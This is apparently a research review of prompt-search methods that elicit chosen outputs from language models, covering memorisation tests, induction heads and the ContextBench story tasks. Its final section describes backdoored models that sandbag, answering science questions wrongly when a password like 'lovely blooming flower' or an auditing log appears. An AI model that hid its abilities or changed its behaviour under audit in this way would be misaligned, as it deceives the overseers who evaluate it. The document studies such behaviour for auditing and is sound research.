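| Supervised training only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| Round 1 (DPO) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| Mixture of all four rounds | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

These figures are probably averages per token, although the paper's formula defines the scores as log-probabilities of whole strings. Under that definition, a score of −1.229 would mean that prompts from the investigator with supervised training alone typically gave a whole passage a probability of 29%. An entropy of 0.897 would mean that this investigator had the equivalent of about 2.5 equally likely prompts for each target. Both are hard to believe for free text, but Li and colleagues don't explain how they normalised the figures.

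On that reading, DPO raised the typical probability of a target token from 0.29 to 0.40, and the mixture's best prompts reached 0.59. Gains per token multiply over the length of a string, so if the targets averaged 64 tokens, DPO would make a typical target about 340 million times more probable.

Even so, a high score doesn't guarantee that the model will produce the target, and the table doesn't show how often it did. The table also leaves out the original passages' scores, so readers can't check whether the investigators met the stated goal.

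The mixture's average score and entropy equal the averages of the four rounds to three decimals, so only its best score adds new information. The mixture's average score is worse than DPO's (−1.150 against −0.922), but its best score over several attempts is better (−0.528 against −0.621). This suggests that different strategies suit different targets.

The mixture still contains the DPO investigator, which writes about a quarter of its prompts. Li and colleagues report that the mixture covers the full range of repetition rates. An auditor who samples many prompts and keeps only the one with the highest score may therefore still end up with a copy. To benefit from the extra rounds, the auditor has to read more than the top result.

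### Are the later prompts free of the answer?

Li and colleagues show the prompt each stage produced for one target, a passage about the red panda. The passage begins "Long and 3-6 kg in weight", names the animal's native region, genus and family, and explains that the red panda isn't closely related to the giant panda. Excluding function words like "the" and "of", the target has 24 different words, and the third column counts how many of them each prompt contains.

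| Stage | What the prompt contains | Target words in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | A zoo's description of a popular animal | 4 |
| Round 1 (DPO) | Nearly the whole target, reworded at the start | 19 |
| Round 2 | A list of names, size and weight | 5 |
| Round 3 | A report on a study of the red panda | 4 |

The DPO prompt is an example of copying rather than an echo, because it contains no instruction to repeat. This model wasn't trained to follow instructions, so the words "repeat after me" may not have mattered much in the other example either.

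By this count, the later prompts contain a little of the answer, about as much as the supervised investigator's prompt does. The round 2 prompt gives a weight in kilograms, as the target does. Both later prompts end with an opening bracket and a length in feet, "(2-3 ft." and "(2.5 ft.", and the target begins with "Long". As in the garbled prompts that Rakotonirina and colleagues studied, the last few tokens seem to explain how the output starts.

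Some of the added content is wrong. Round 2 lists "Congo Red Panda" as a common name, and round 3 describes the red panda as the world's first endangered species. An auditor who read these prompts as clues to the original passage would be misled, because they are plausible texts that happen to lead towards the target. An auditor can safely infer little from them beyond the subject.

A ban on shared tokens wouldn't sort these cases, since all four prompts contain "red panda" and the ban would reject them all.

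For the quotation about magic, the investigator found the prompt "Famous quote from JK. Rowling: Words are our" in a later round. Li and colleagues call this strategy a topic heading. The prompt shares no words with the target, but it names the quotation's author and supplies the words that lead into it. If the model has memorised the quotation, it only has to continue it. If the original text also introduced this quotation, the investigator has more or less found the intended cause. Otherwise, this is task switching by quotation, but the prompt gets the same score.

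Li and colleagues call repetition "one valid strategy", though elsewhere they give it as an example of satisfying the goal in an uninteresting way. Both descriptions are fair for their purpose, which is to map the variety of prompts that produce a behaviour. Repetition is less satisfactory for an auditor who wants the intended cause. They could have tested whether the prompts recovered that cause, since they had the original passage for every target, but they compared prompts only by score.

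### How a transformer continues repeated text

Li and colleagues attribute the collapse to a repetition bias in transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer processes text in layers, each with several attention heads that move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads that together continue a repeated sequence.

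Suppose the prompt contains "the bridge is closed", the output so far is "the bridge", and each word is one token.

1. In an earlier layer, a head adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The "is" in the prompt now carries the information that it follows "bridge".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the newest token, "bridge", looks for positions that carry the record "follows bridge". The best match is the "is" in the prompt.
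3. The induction head copies the identity of that token forward and raises the logit of "is" as the next token.

After the model outputs "is", the same steps lead to "closed". *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the circuit needs two layers because the earlier "is" and the later "bridge" initially share no information. A head in the first layer has to attach the record to the earlier "is" before a head in the second layer can find it.

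The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs the model has never seen together. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. An investigator can therefore use copying for both a passage about pandas and a line about magic, which is probably why the method suits it so well.

The score also favors copying prompts, because log p(y | x) computes each target token's probability with the earlier target tokens already in place. If the model would almost never start the copy by itself, only the first token gets a low probability. For example, if the first token of a 64-token target has a probability of 0.01 and the other 63 have 0.95 each, the average score per token is −0.12, compared with −0.92 for a prompt that gives every token 0.4.

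This is close to the actual DPO average of −0.922, so that investigator probably didn't copy every target exactly. The red panda prompt, for instance, leaves out the opening words about length and weight.

### Evidence on repetition

*Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (Vaidya, Turek and Huth, 2023) compares how well the smallest GPT-2 and 100 people predicted words in passages of 40 to 100 words, each repeated one to three times. After one presentation, GPT-2 predicted the repeated words almost perfectly, while the people improved only gradually. On one passage, the correlation between the model's accuracy and the people's fell from 0.87 on the first presentation to 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third. An auditor's intuition about how much a repeated phrase should matter is therefore a poor guide to its effect on a model.

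Learning to copy helps a model predict text. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) found that about 60% of the tokens in an educational web collection had already appeared in the preceding text, within a window of about 4,000 tokens. Common words like "the" must account for some of that, so the share of useful copying is smaller.

There is also direct evidence that the match between tokens matters. In *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), whose models include Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the first A in a sequence of the form A, B, …, A with a different token reduced the induction heads' direct push towards B to between −1% and 4% of its former strength.

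A single pair of heads is too simple an explanation for large models, though. Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence only for small models, and mostly correlations for large ones. In eight small open models, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that switching off the strongest induction head damaged copying, but switching off the part of the same layer that processes each position separately did at least as much damage. Longer matches also matter more than the example suggests. On ordinary prose, matches of a single token account for under 2% of attention, according to *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026).

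Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, treat a single earlier copy as insufficient to make a model start repeating. They collected sequences that the open Pythia models had fallen into repeating, then presented each sequence twice in a new prompt. This always restarted the loop, and the model's confidence rose with each repetition. They also found that partly different heads were active when a loop arose from ordinary text, so more than one mechanism can produce the same repetitive output.

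Copying also has limits. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus on strings of 1,000 letters. Each string repeats a short block of a's and b's, with some letters flipped at random. The same short sequences then occur many times with different letters after them, so finding a match doesn't determine the next letter. Most targets in an audit are ordinary sentences and don't have this problem.

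Other heads seem to copy meaning rather than exact tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified heads in four open models that copy whole words or names as units of meaning. Switching these off made the models worse at translating and producing synonyms, but not at exact copying. Switching off the token-copying heads had roughly the opposite effect in three of the models, and the results for the fourth were less clear. Without its token-copying heads, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate. With 32 of them switched off, it paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have repeated exactly.

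This may explain why synonyms and translations still work in a prompt when an auditor bans the target's own tokens. The ban removes the exact matches that the token-copying heads need, but a French translation still provides the meaning that the other heads use.

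## A memorisation test that requires the prompt to be shorter than the output

An auditor can limit the length of the prompt instead of banning the target's words. A prompt with fewer tokens than the target is too short to contain the target, and usually too short to contain a full translation of it. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used this limit to test whether a model has memorised a passage from its training data.

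The test was designed with copyright disputes in mind. One existing definition counted a training passage as memorised if anyone could find a prompt that produced it. By that definition, a model that repeats text on request has memorised everything it was trained on.

The auditor here wants to know whether the model has stored the words, not what led to an output in real use. Getting a quotation by naming its source is good evidence of this because the name doesn't contain the words, although it would be task switching in an audit that looks for a cause. For example, one prompt from the search included "Harry Potter quoted" and "brave theme", and the model produced a remark by Dumbledore about choices and abilities.

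### The compression ratio

Let |y| be the number of tokens in the target y, and let x* be the shortest prompt whose greedy completion is y. The adversarial compression ratio (ACR) is:

ACR = |y| / |x*|

A training passage counts as memorised if its ratio is above a threshold, which Schwarzschild and colleagues set to 1 in their experiments.

Schwarzschild and colleagues illustrate the test with the line "To be or not to be, that is the question." The line has 12 tokens, and they found a 4-token prompt that produces it, "urgesTOBE quote!" The ratio of output length to prompt length is 3, so the line counts as memorised. For a 26-token sentence that begins "The power of light struck him", the shortest prompt they found had 45 tokens. Its ratio is 0.58, so it doesn't count as memorised.

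If the prompt were the Hamlet line itself, it would have 12 tokens and the ratio would be 1, which is too low to pass the test. Adding a three-token instruction to repeat the line would lower the ratio to 0.8.

However, the limit restricts only the number of tokens in the prompt, not their content, so a short instruction can still generate a very long regular string. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention the example "count from 1 to 1000". If the prompt has ten tokens, and each number and comma in the output is one token, the ratio of output to prompt length is about 200, although the model only has to be able to count. They call such cases a grey area and leave them aside because they are interested in creative works.

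A prompt can also supply the rare words of a passage and leave the model to predict the common ones. Suppose the target is "the bridge is closed until further notice because of high winds" and the prompt is "Notice: bridge closed, winds". If each word and punctuation mark is one token, the target has 11 tokens and the prompt has 6. If a model completed this prompt with the target, the ratio would be 11/6, or about 1.8, even if the model had never seen the sentence.

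In some published examples, the prompt contains part of the output. "TOBE" supplies the opening of the Hamlet line, although the model still has to provide the rest. In another example, the search added "Iron imper" to the request "Give me a famous quote." Llama-2-7B-chat then gave a quotation that begins "Imperfection is beauty". Not counting the request, the search had compressed the quotation to two tokens, and one of them, "imper", is the start of the quotation's first word.

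*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can in principle hold about 1,500 bits, or 15 bits per token. Ordinary text needs only about 5.3 bits per token, based on the average cross-entropy of 3.7 nats that Thompson and colleagues measured. A perfectly efficient prompt could therefore specify almost three tokens of ordinary text per prompt token, reaching a ratio of almost 3 without any memorisation. No model is known to use prompts that efficiently, so only experiments can show whether a threshold of 1 is high enough.

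### Searching for the shortest prompt

The search program, MiniPrompt, runs GCG at different prompt lengths. It starts with five random tokens and allows GCG up to 200 steps. If GCG finds a prompt that produces the target, the program tries again with one token fewer. If GCG fails, the program adds five tokens and raises the step limit by 20%.

For example, suppose GCG fails with 5 tokens, succeeds with 10 and 9, and fails with 8. The next length would be 13, but the program already has a prompt of 9 tokens, so it stops. For a 12-token target, the ratio is then 12/9, or about 1.33.

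A single failure at 8 tokens ends this search, although another random start might have succeeded. The shortest possible prompt may therefore be shorter than the one the program finds, and the true ratio higher. Schwarzschild and colleagues also tried random search in place of GCG. It performed slightly worse but showed the same differences between kinds of text. We can't infer from this what a stronger search would find, which might include short prompts for text the model has never seen.

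### Random strings, news and famous quotations

Schwarzschild and colleagues checked the test on Pythia models, whose training data is public. The table shows the results for the version with 1.4 billion parameters.

| Target text | Average ratio | Share with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random token strings, 3 to 17 tokens long | at most 1 | 0% |
| Associated Press sentences from November 2023 | at most 1 | 0% |
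| Famous quotations | 1.17 | 47% |
| The same quotations, paraphrased by ChatGPT | 0.68 | 11% |

The random strings are a very weak control. In greedy completion each prompt has only one output, so there can't be more compressible strings than there are shorter prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, strings of a given length outnumber shorter prompts by about 50,000 to 1, so at most about one random string in 50,000 can have a ratio above 1, however good the search is. A sample of 100 was therefore almost certain to contain none.

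The news sentences are a better control, because a model can predict part of a sentence it has never seen. They date from well after the Pythia models were trained, and the search never found a prompt shorter than the sentence.

The paraphrases are harder to interpret. Schwarzschild and colleagues take the drop from 47% to 11% as a sign that the test measures memory for exact wording, but about 11 of the 100 paraphrases still passed. Some may be very close to the original or appear in the training data, and others may be false positives. The explanation matters because they also state that they never observed compression of text from outside the training data.

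They found some memorised sentences in Wikipedia too, such as "The Burton is a historic apartment building located at Indianapolis, Indiana." They explain that such strings appear many times on the internet. But the sentence is also formulaic, so a prompt with little more than the two names may be enough for a model that has learned the formula.

A stricter threshold might help, such as the ratio that an ordinary compression program achieves on the same passage. With SMAZ, a program for short texts, far fewer passages counted as memorised. But SMAZ uses only a fixed list of common letter sequences, so its ratio is a poor measure of how easily a language model can predict a sentence.

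Schwarzschild and colleagues also used the test to check whether attempts to make a model forget text had worked. Feng and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the original test, later found that the results of such checks can depend on the form of answer the auditor asks for. They regard a positive result as strong evidence that the information is in the model, and a negative result as inconclusive.

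### A remark newer than the model

The strongest challenge to positive results comes from Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They ran the published code on Llama 2 13B and its chat version, with eight targets for each model. In 11 of the 16 runs, the code reported success for a prompt that didn't produce the target.

The code checks each target token with the correct earlier tokens already in place. This is mathematically equivalent to greedy completion. But the search stops at the first match, when the correct token may be only slightly more likely than the next candidate, and a small rounding difference can then change the output. Cooper and colleagues don't claim that this error affected the published results.

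They instead relaxed the condition, requiring the probabilities of the target's tokens to have a geometric mean of at least 0.9. The search then found a 14-token prompt for a 17-token line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" (a target-to-prompt ratio of 1.21). It also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model's training (a ratio of 1.05).

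The Brunson prompt includes "allowed", "worst", "think", "possible scenario" and "THEN go do about", all words from his remark. Most of the missing words are ones like "to", "the", "but" and "have", which a model can predict easily. The Gretzky prompt shares no content words with its target.

This is only one example, and it succeeded narrowly, since one more prompt token would have brought the ratio down to 1. The relaxed condition is also weaker than it sounds, because an average probability of 0.9 per token gives the whole 23-token remark a probability of only about 9%, and greedy completion might still produce something else. Even so, the example is good evidence that a ratio slightly above 1 doesn't prove memorisation, though it casts much less doubt on a ratio of 3.

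Cooper and colleagues suggest a penalty for reused words. If o is the number of target tokens that the prompt reuses, and λ is the cost of each, the ratio becomes:

|y| / (|x*| + λ · o)

The Brunson remark has ten reused tokens, so a λ of just over 0.1 would push its ratio below 1. The Gretzky line would keep its ratio of 1.21. Cooper and colleagues haven't tested the penalty. Like the ban on shared tokens, it would miss synonyms and translations.

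Prompts can supply rare words without any token-by-token search. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned models on some books, then gave them plot summaries of excerpts from others. For each summary, they asked for a paragraph as long as the excerpt, in the style of the book's author. They reported that the outputs covered up to 85–90% of a book, counting every match of at least five consecutive words. Each summary was about half as long as its excerpt, so requiring the prompt to be shorter than the output wouldn't necessarily have excluded it on its own.

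In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) invents an example in which the summary mentions "two cups", the model writes "two cups on the table", and the book happens to contain the same five words. Liu and colleagues discard five-word sequences that also appear in the prompt, but that would not remove this match. Cooper accepts the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as genuine, and gives 50 tokens as the usual minimum for such claims. The Hamlet and Gretzky lines are both far shorter than that.

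### Memorised or merely predictable

Even a prompt that contains none of the target's words may produce text that the model never memorised. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) lists examples such as consecutive calendar dates and the letters of the alphabet. Cooper and colleagues object that this work didn't remove near-copies from the training data, so some of its other examples may reflect memorisation. The objection is weaker for dates and alphabets, because a model can continue them from the pattern.

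Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a test for text that is common everywhere. Let p be the beginning of a training passage and s the rest. The passage counts as memorised only if it meets both conditions:

P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

Here m and n are thresholds, and P(s) is the average probability of s after many other beginnings drawn from the training data. If "John Doe" is likely after almost any beginning, its high probability after "The murder was committed by" is little evidence of memorisation. In the largest Llama and OPT models tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that older methods would label as memorised failed this test.

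Tiwari and colleagues consider it unclear whether the compression ratio can make this distinction. But their test doesn't solve the problem for searched prompts, and they exclude such searches from its scope. An echo would pass easily, because the test removes text that is likely after any prompt but not text that the prompt supplies. If "Repeat exactly: the bridge is closed" gives the target a probability of 0.9, and other beginnings give it an average probability of one in a hundred million, the second ratio is 90 million.

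*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) sets a separate threshold for each string. A string counts as memorised once the model predicts it better than a model trained without it ever does. This directly measures what training on the string adds, but it requires retraining the model for every string, which is impractical for large models.

Cooper and colleagues avoid retraining by comparing texts instead. They apply the same procedure to the passage in question and to N similar texts that the model can't have seen, called controls. If k controls score at least as high as the passage, then:

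p-value = (1 + k) / (N + 1)

They claim memorisation only if the p-value is at or below a false-positive rate chosen beforehand. The Gretzky line's ratio of 1.21 is higher than the Brunson remark's 1.05, but with only one control the lowest possible p-value is 0.5. A false-positive rate of 5% requires at least 19 controls. Schwarzschild and colleagues report that a search for a difficult target can take up to about ten hours, so 19 searches could take nearly eight days.

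Comparing results on training passages with results on newer ones can account for echoing without restricting the prompt. Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat 3,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 3,000 newer ones. It reproduced 70.1% of the first group and 70.6% of the second, so repeating a passage in this test is not evidence of memorisation.

They also gave the base version of the model 50 tokens of a Wikipedia passage and checked whether its continuation matched the passage exactly. The next 10 tokens matched for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the newer ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be ordinary prediction. The next 50 tokens matched for 0.74% of the training passages and 0.04% of the newer ones. The 0.04% was a single match, which involved text that the model had probably seen.

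The result depends on how similar the controls are to the famous sayings. News sentences often contain names and figures that are hard to guess, while a saying like Gretzky's consists mostly of common words. Schwarzschild and colleagues' news control may therefore have been too easy to pass, and they ran it only on Pythia, not on the Llama and Phi models. A better control for a famous saying is a similar remark made after the model's training, if it doesn't repeat an older one.

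## Changing one sentence of a story to change its next word

Limiting the length of the prompt doesn't prevent copying when the target is a single word, because one word fits into any prompt. One set of tasks in ContextBench has single-word targets. A short story stops just before a word, and a program may rewrite one sentence to make a chosen word more likely than the model's usual prediction. Graham and colleagues first posted the benchmark in June 2025 and revised it in 2026.

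In one story, Mrs. Chen plants tomatoes in spring, and the last sentence begins "By August, her garden was". The default next word is "lush" and the target is "dead". A person who tried the task wrote that Mrs. Chen watered the plants sporadically and often skipped weeks. In these tasks, the word is meant to change because of an event like this, which makes the target a sensible ending to the story.

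### Scoring an edit by two words

The score is the target's logit (its raw number before conversion to a probability) minus the default word's logit:

score = logit(target) − logit(default) = log( P(target) / P(default) )

Graham and colleagues report how much an edit improves this score over the original text. An improvement of 3.9, for example, makes the target about 50 times more likely.

The score compares only "dead" and "lush". Suppose "lush" has a probability of 0.30 and "dead" 0.03, so the score is −2.3. A garbled edit might lower "lush" to 0.001 and "dead" to 0.003. This raises the score by 3.4, to 1.1, even though "dead" is now ten times less likely and the model will probably continue with some third word. The score that Thompson and colleagues used for "dog" doesn't have this problem, because it compares the target with the most likely other word.

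The revised benchmark has 100 handwritten stories. The first version describes 65, 26 on everyday topics and 39 that test for biased completions, although its results cover 66. In one of the bias stories, a woman wears a hijab to a job interview, and in the last sentence the interviewer considers her appearance either "apt" or "odd". Each story in the first version has one default word and five alternative targets, but the main results use only the first target.

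### Five ways of writing the edit

EPO and GCG start from the story's original sentence and replace its tokens. In EPO-Assist, a version of EPO, OpenAI's chatbot model GPT-4o occasionally rewrites the current candidates as natural sentences, which then go back into the search. Graham and colleagues also gave GPT-4o both words and asked it to write edits by itself, and they had a person write one edit per story.

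The table gives results from the first version. For each story, the last column uses only the best edit whose cross-entropy is between 3 and 9. None of GCG's edits fell in that range, so Graham and colleagues left GCG out of the comparison.

| Method | Edits per story | Average improvement, all edits | Average improvement, best edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 10.8 | 1.03 | 3.91 |
| EPO-Assist | 8.0 | 0.86 | 3.07 |
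| GPT-4o | 6.8 | 1.36 | 3.52 |
| Human | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Methods with more attempts have an advantage in the last column, and the person had only one attempt. GPT-4o has the best average over all edits, which isn't surprising because a chatbot can easily write a sentence that leads to a known word.

Graham and colleagues conclude that EPO-Assist narrowly beats EPO, because its best edit scored higher on 60.6% of the stories. But EPO has the higher average and median in the table (the medians are 4.35 and 2.94). Both results can be correct if EPO wins less often but by larger margins. The paper doesn't discuss the difference, so it isn't clear which method an auditor should prefer by this score.

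### What the edits changed

One published edit solves the task as intended by giving a hiker unsuitable gear. The target word then follows from the story, and a reader would predict it for the same reason the model does.

Other edits reach the target differently:

| Target (default) | Method | Edit | Why the target becomes likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rash" (sound) | EPO | "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plusfever headache" | A rash is also a skin condition. |
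| "vulnerable" (secure) | EPO | Adds "however" after a description of new locks and an alarm system | The word announces a contrast. |
| "rash" (sound) | EPO-Assist | "Many criticized the politician's proposals as rash and thoughtless." | The edit contains the target. |
| "dead" (lush) | EPO-Assist | "A swarm of dead bees invaded the entire crop, killing everything" | The edit contains the target, but also a reason for it. |

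One story ends with economic experts finding a politician's healthcare plan either "rash" or "sound". Here "rash" can only mean hasty, but the model uses the same token for the skin condition, so the token's logit rises when the context suggests either meaning. Shingles causes a rash, and "fever" and "headache" also fit the medical meaning. Graham and colleagues remark that the search will use anything that improves the score.

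The edit to the locks story is smaller. The original sentence, "He installed new locks and an advanced alarm system", makes "secure" the natural ending. With "however" after it, the model expects bad news and prefers "vulnerable", although the story contains no bad news. (Graham and colleagues call "however" a conjunction. Strictly it is an adverb, but it does the same work here.)

When an edit contains the target, the model copies it, but induction heads don't fully explain the copying. Those heads copy a word when the token before it appears again, and in the politician's story "rash" follows "as" in the edit but "be" at the end. The model may make words from the recent text more likely in general, as it did with "dog".

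### How often the search inserts the target

Graham and colleagues checked 20 stories by hand. They found the target word in 8 of 20 edits by EPO, 8 of 20 by GCG and 2 of 20 by EPO-Assist. The edits rarely changed meanings or added conjunctions.

The count shows that EPO inserts the target word more often than it reverses a sentence by adding a conjunction, whereas the paper's text says it does the first "sometimes" and the second "often". The count is probably the better guide, because a reader browsing the results will tend to notice memorable edits like "shingles" and "however" more than an inserted target word.

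A sample of 20 is small, so these rates are uncertain. EPO inserted the target word in 8 of 20 stories (40%), with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 61% by Wilson's method. EPO-Assist inserted it in 2 of 20, with an interval of 3% to 30%, which overlaps with EPO's. If the two methods really inserted the word equally often, a difference at least this large would still arise in about 6% of such samples. This calculation treats the two sets of edits as independent. If both methods edited the same 20 stories, a story-by-story comparison would be more exact.

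"Rare" also needs some caution. A shortcut that appears once in 20 edits could have a true rate of up to about 25%.

EPO-Assist looks worse in the published examples than in the count. The first version prints four stories with one edit from each method. The target appears in three of EPO-Assist's four edits ("less", "dead" and "rash") and in two of GCG's ("DEAD" and "Rash"), but in none by EPO, GPT-4o or the person. Four chosen examples are weak evidence, but the instructions to GPT-4o may explain the difference. The text of the first version states that EPO-Assist isn't told the target word, but the instructions in the appendix have a slot for that word. The revised instructions describe the target as unknown.

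Even then, GPT-4o can take the word from EPO's drafts. Its instructions ask it to keep the key trigger words in some of its rewrites, and an inserted "rash" is an obvious one to keep. If GPT-4o keeps it, the rewrite turns a clumsy copy into a fluent one, which is harder to notice.

### Discarding edits that contain the target

Graham and colleagues' remedy for inserted words is to discard every candidate that contains the target. If the count is typical, this simple filter removes by far the most common shortcut.

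The timing of the filter matters because EPO builds new candidates by changing old ones. Once "rash" enters a successful candidate, most later ones may inherit it, and filtering only at the end could leave nothing useful. Filtering at every round steers the search away from "rash" from the start, although the search may then find "shingles" instead.

The rule also has to define what counts as containing a word. GCG's "DEAD" and "Rash" would pass a case-sensitive filter. A filter that ignores case and looks for the letters anywhere would catch them, but it would also reject "crash" and "trash" when the target is "rash", and "unless" when the target is "less". Matching whole words and ignoring case seems best here, and with single-word targets it is easier than the elaborate ban that Jones and colleagues needed.

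Such filters don't catch "shingles" or "however", and they also miss close synonyms, such as EPO-Assist's "ineffective" for the target "inept". Banning synonyms as well would remove some of the edits the auditor wants. For example, the person's edit for the politician's story contains "hastily", which is close to "rash", but it describes how he compiled the plan and so gives a real reason for the experts' verdict.

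The same is true of some edits that contain the target itself. In the savings story, EPO-Assist wrote "Unplanned costs ensured he always had less than anticipated." Unplanned costs are a good reason for having less at the end of the summer. An auditor could remove the second half of the sentence, which contains "less", and run the model again rather than discard the edit. If the costs alone still make "less" more likely, the edit contains an intended cause. The sentence about the politician's critics would contain no comparable reason without "rash and thoughtless".

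### Keeping cross-entropy between 3 and 9

The other remedy is to limit the edit's cross-entropy, which is high for text to which the model assigns low probability. Graham and colleagues compare methods only on edits with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The typical token has a probability of about 1 in 20 at a cross-entropy of 3 and about 1 in 8,100 at 9.

The upper limit is generous. Ordinary text averaged 3.7 in Thompson and colleagues' measurements, and their near-gibberish prompt for "dog" had a cross-entropy of 8.81, so it would have passed. (They used a different model, so the comparison is rough.)

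The lower limit guards against repetition, which is highly predictable. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) repeated a sentence by hand and found that the probability of its tokens rose almost steadily with the number of copies. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) reports the same effect for a sentence about a peaceful cemetery. The sentence's tokens quickly became nearly certain.

Suppose an edit has an average cross-entropy of 4 and the search repeats it twice. If the model gives each repeated token a probability of 0.9, the two copies have a cross-entropy of only 0.105 each. The average for the whole text is then:

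(4 + 0.105 + 0.105) / 3 = 1.40

EPO subtracts λ times the cross-entropy from the score, so with λ at 1 the repetition adds 2.6 points, even if it has no effect on the target word. That is large compared with the average improvement of 3.9 for EPO's best edits. A lower limit of 3 excludes such an edit from the results.

Some evidence suggests that 3 is a sensible limit. *Mirostat* (2020) measured how often sequences of tokens recur in text written by language models. Repetition of short sequences fell gradually as cross-entropy rose, while longer sequences almost never recurred above a cross-entropy of 3. If the paper's figure is in bits, as is common, it equals about 2.1 in the units used here, so the limit of 3 leaves some margin.

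But repeating a single word hardly affects the average. In a twelve-token edit with ten ordinary tokens at 4 and two repeated ones at 0.1, the cross-entropy is still 3.35. Inserting the target word once has even less effect, so the lower limit doesn't prevent the most common shortcut. It also excludes some ordinary writing. If cross-entropy followed a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation that Thompson and colleagues measured, about a quarter of ordinary passages would fall below 3.

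The range can also change which method looks best. Graham and colleagues tried EPO-Assist with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, in place of GPT-4o:

| Helper model | Average cross-entropy | Average improvement in score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.46 | 2.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.38 | 1.71 |

The larger model produced stronger edits on average, but many of them were probably above the limit of 9. Among edits within the range, the version with GPT-4o-mini won 60% of the comparisons.

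Cross-entropy measures readability well. Five people rated 80 edits from the story task for fluency, and their average ratings followed the cross-entropy closely (a rank correlation of 0.94). The edits came from EPO, its two variants and GPT-4o, so they probably included little heavy repetition, where the measure fails. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that cross-entropy favours generic sentences and repeated words, and that it depends on the model that computes it.

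A readable edit isn't necessarily closer to the intended cause, though. When Melamed and colleagues added a fluency penalty to their search for evil twins, the prompts became more fluent and had fewer strange tokens, but they matched the original prompt's effect less well. Allowing only common English tokens didn't improve the match. In the story task, "The minister was at home with shingles" is fluent but might still lead to "rash" for the wrong reason.

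### Are "rash" and "however" worth knowing about?

Graham and colleagues argue that shortcuts can be informative. That seems right for a few shortcuts, but an auditor has to find out what a particular shortcut shows, and the score doesn't help with that.

The alternative targets in the dataset allow an easy test. Suppose the politician's story also had "hasty" as a target. An edit in which he writes the plan in one night should make both words more likely, while mentioning shingles should make only "rash" more likely. If shingles also made "hasty" more likely, the medical explanation would be wrong, or at least incomplete, and the auditor would have found something more interesting, perhaps that any sign of trouble makes the model predict criticism.

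If the logit of "hasty" doesn't change, the auditor has learned that a medical word can raise the logit of "rash" in a sentence where the medical meaning makes no sense. This could matter for a system that uses the probability of one word as its verdict, since mentioning an unrelated illness could change the result. It doesn't explain when the model would expect economists to find a healthcare plan hasty, which is what the story was about.

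"However" would pass this test because it should make "unsafe" or "exposed" more likely along with "vulnerable", since all of them contrast with the good locks. The word filter and the cross-entropy range wouldn't exclude it either, so it looks like an intended edit.

In the savings story, the person's edit began "However, he kept spending his money". If "however" is deleted, the spending is still a reason for having less. In the locks story, deleting the word leaves only the original sentence about locks and an alarm, so the edit supplied no reason.

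It is less clear what the result does show, because a human reader would also expect bad news after "however". The completion is a reasonable guess about where the story is going and not obviously a fault. The auditor could ask the model whether the house is secure. If it still answers yes, the edit changed only the model's prediction of what the author would write next. But if it answers no, its assessment of the house has changed because of a single word that adds no facts. That would be worth reporting for a model that monitors another model's work, one of the uses proposed in *Eliciting bad contexts*, because an attacker may be able to add such a word too.

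The bias stories need a further comparison. Suppose the target is "odd" and an edit makes it more likely as the interviewer's opinion of the woman in the hijab. The auditor should then make the same edit in a version of the story where the applicant wears ordinary office clothes. If the edit inserts the word "odd", it will probably raise the word's logit in both versions, which would not be evidence of bias. An edit that raises the logit only when she wears the hijab would be evidence of bias, even if it does so through a conjunction.

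## Backdoored models: changing the task instead of finding the trigger

The story tasks have no single correct edit, so someone has to judge whether an edit changes the story or only plays on a word. Results from backdoored models are easier to judge because the people who train such a model choose its trigger and can compare that trigger directly with the prompt that a search returns.

Graham and colleagues included a few backdoored models in ContextBench. The search rarely found their triggers. Many of its prompts produced the backdoored behaviour in other ways, such as replacing the question the model had to answer.

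### The models and their triggers

Most of the models imitate sandbagging, which means deliberately giving wrong answers to hide an ability. A model that did this only during safety tests would look less capable than it is.

| Model | Trigger | Behaviour | What the search tries to raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password (three models) | "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower" | Wrong answers to science questions | The probability of a wrong answer relative to the correct one |
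| Auditing | A system log indicating that someone is auditing the model | Wrong answers to science questions | The same |
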